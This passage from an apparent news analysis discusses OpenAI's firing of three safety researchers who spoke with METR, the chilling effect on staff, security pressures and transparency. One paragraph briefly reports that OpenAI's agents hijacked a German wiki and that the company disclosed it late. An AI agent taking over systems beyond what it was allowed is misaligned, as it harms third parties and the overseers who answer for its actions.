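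The views of people still at OpenAI are much harder to find out. Forlini described a debate inside the company, and Wang said that colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three of them. She urged employees to take a stand. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that staff had posted widely on social media while Altman was out of his job in 2023. Nearly all employees threatened to leave then in support of Altman, but nobody has reported a comparable threat on behalf of the three safety researchers. Employees may believe OpenAI's account, know too little to judge it, or be afraid to object, and outsiders can't tell which.

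### How one dismissal can silence many people

The researchers' main warning in the letter was that if OpenAI fires people for conduct it treated as normal a month earlier, everyone there "is left guessing where the line is".

If a lab's rules clearly allow employees to discuss test results with METR but not model designs, firing someone for sending designs frightens only the people who might have done the same. If the rules are vague, colleagues know only that someone talked to METR and lost their job. They may stop having legitimate conversations because they can't tell which ones could get them fired.

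News of a firing can sharply increase the financial risk of speaking to outsiders. In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher has $1.5 million in unvested equity and talks to outside experts 50 times a year. If the researcher thinks each conversation carries a one in 10,000 chance of dismissal, the expected loss is about $7,500 a year. If news of a firing raises that to one in 200, the chance of dismissal within a year becomes about 22%, and the expected loss about $330,000. The researcher gets almost no personal benefit from these conversations, since their purpose is to help outsiders spot dangers. Few people will calculate this, but many will start asking a manager for permission, and the manager, who doesn't know which conversations are allowed either, will find it easiest to say no.

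Firing the three researchers discourages their colleagues about as much whether or not OpenAI was right, because they can't see the evidence and a justified dismissal looks the same to them as retaliation. It mostly discourages safety staff, since an alignment researcher may need to call METR every week, while an engineer who works on ChatGPT's payment system has no reason to.

The request to unlock personal phones may have a longer-lasting effect than the dismissals. Employees can only threaten to leave together if they trust each other and have somewhere private to talk. Turner learned about Google's classified Pentagon deal from a Signal group, not from management. Staff who think a security team may ask to read their chats will be slower to join a group like that, even if they never intend to leak anything.

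Nobody has measured how much any of this has changed behaviour at OpenAI. The fired researchers have an interest in saying the effect is large, and OpenAI in denying it. If OpenAI's researchers keep publishing with outside groups and criticising launches under their own names, the effect is probably small.

### What OpenAI has to protect

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and stole details of its AI designs from an employee forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Wilkins reported that the company later installed fingerprint scanners and security airlocks after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Weeks before the firings, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings.

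After all that, a security team could hardly ignore disappearing messages between staff and an outsider if it suspected they were about model designs. A safety researcher has better motives than a spy, but a leaked design may be just as useful to a competitor. Secrecy can also serve safety, because a stolen design could end up with a developer that takes fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner himself complained in 2024 that OpenAI protected its secrets badly. A company also cannot let every employee decide which outsiders to trust. The Right to Warn letter accepted that staff should normally protect trade secrets, even when speaking publicly about risks.

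But OpenAI has also kept quiet about things the public had a stronger claim to know. Nolan reported that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. An employee who told METR about the wiki would have broken confidentiality, without legal protection, to reveal something OpenAI arguably should have disclosed itself. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for reporting such incidents.

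OpenAI might fire someone for leaking because it needs secrecy, but that need doesn't explain why it would leave staff unsure what counts as a leak. It could tell every employee which subjects are off limits, who can approve an outside conversation and which messaging apps to use, without revealing anything about its models. It could also have given the three researchers specific written reasons and let someone independent examine the evidence. OpenAI's board did something similar after the 2023 crisis, when it hired a law firm to investigate Altman's dismissal and published a summary. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of these firings.
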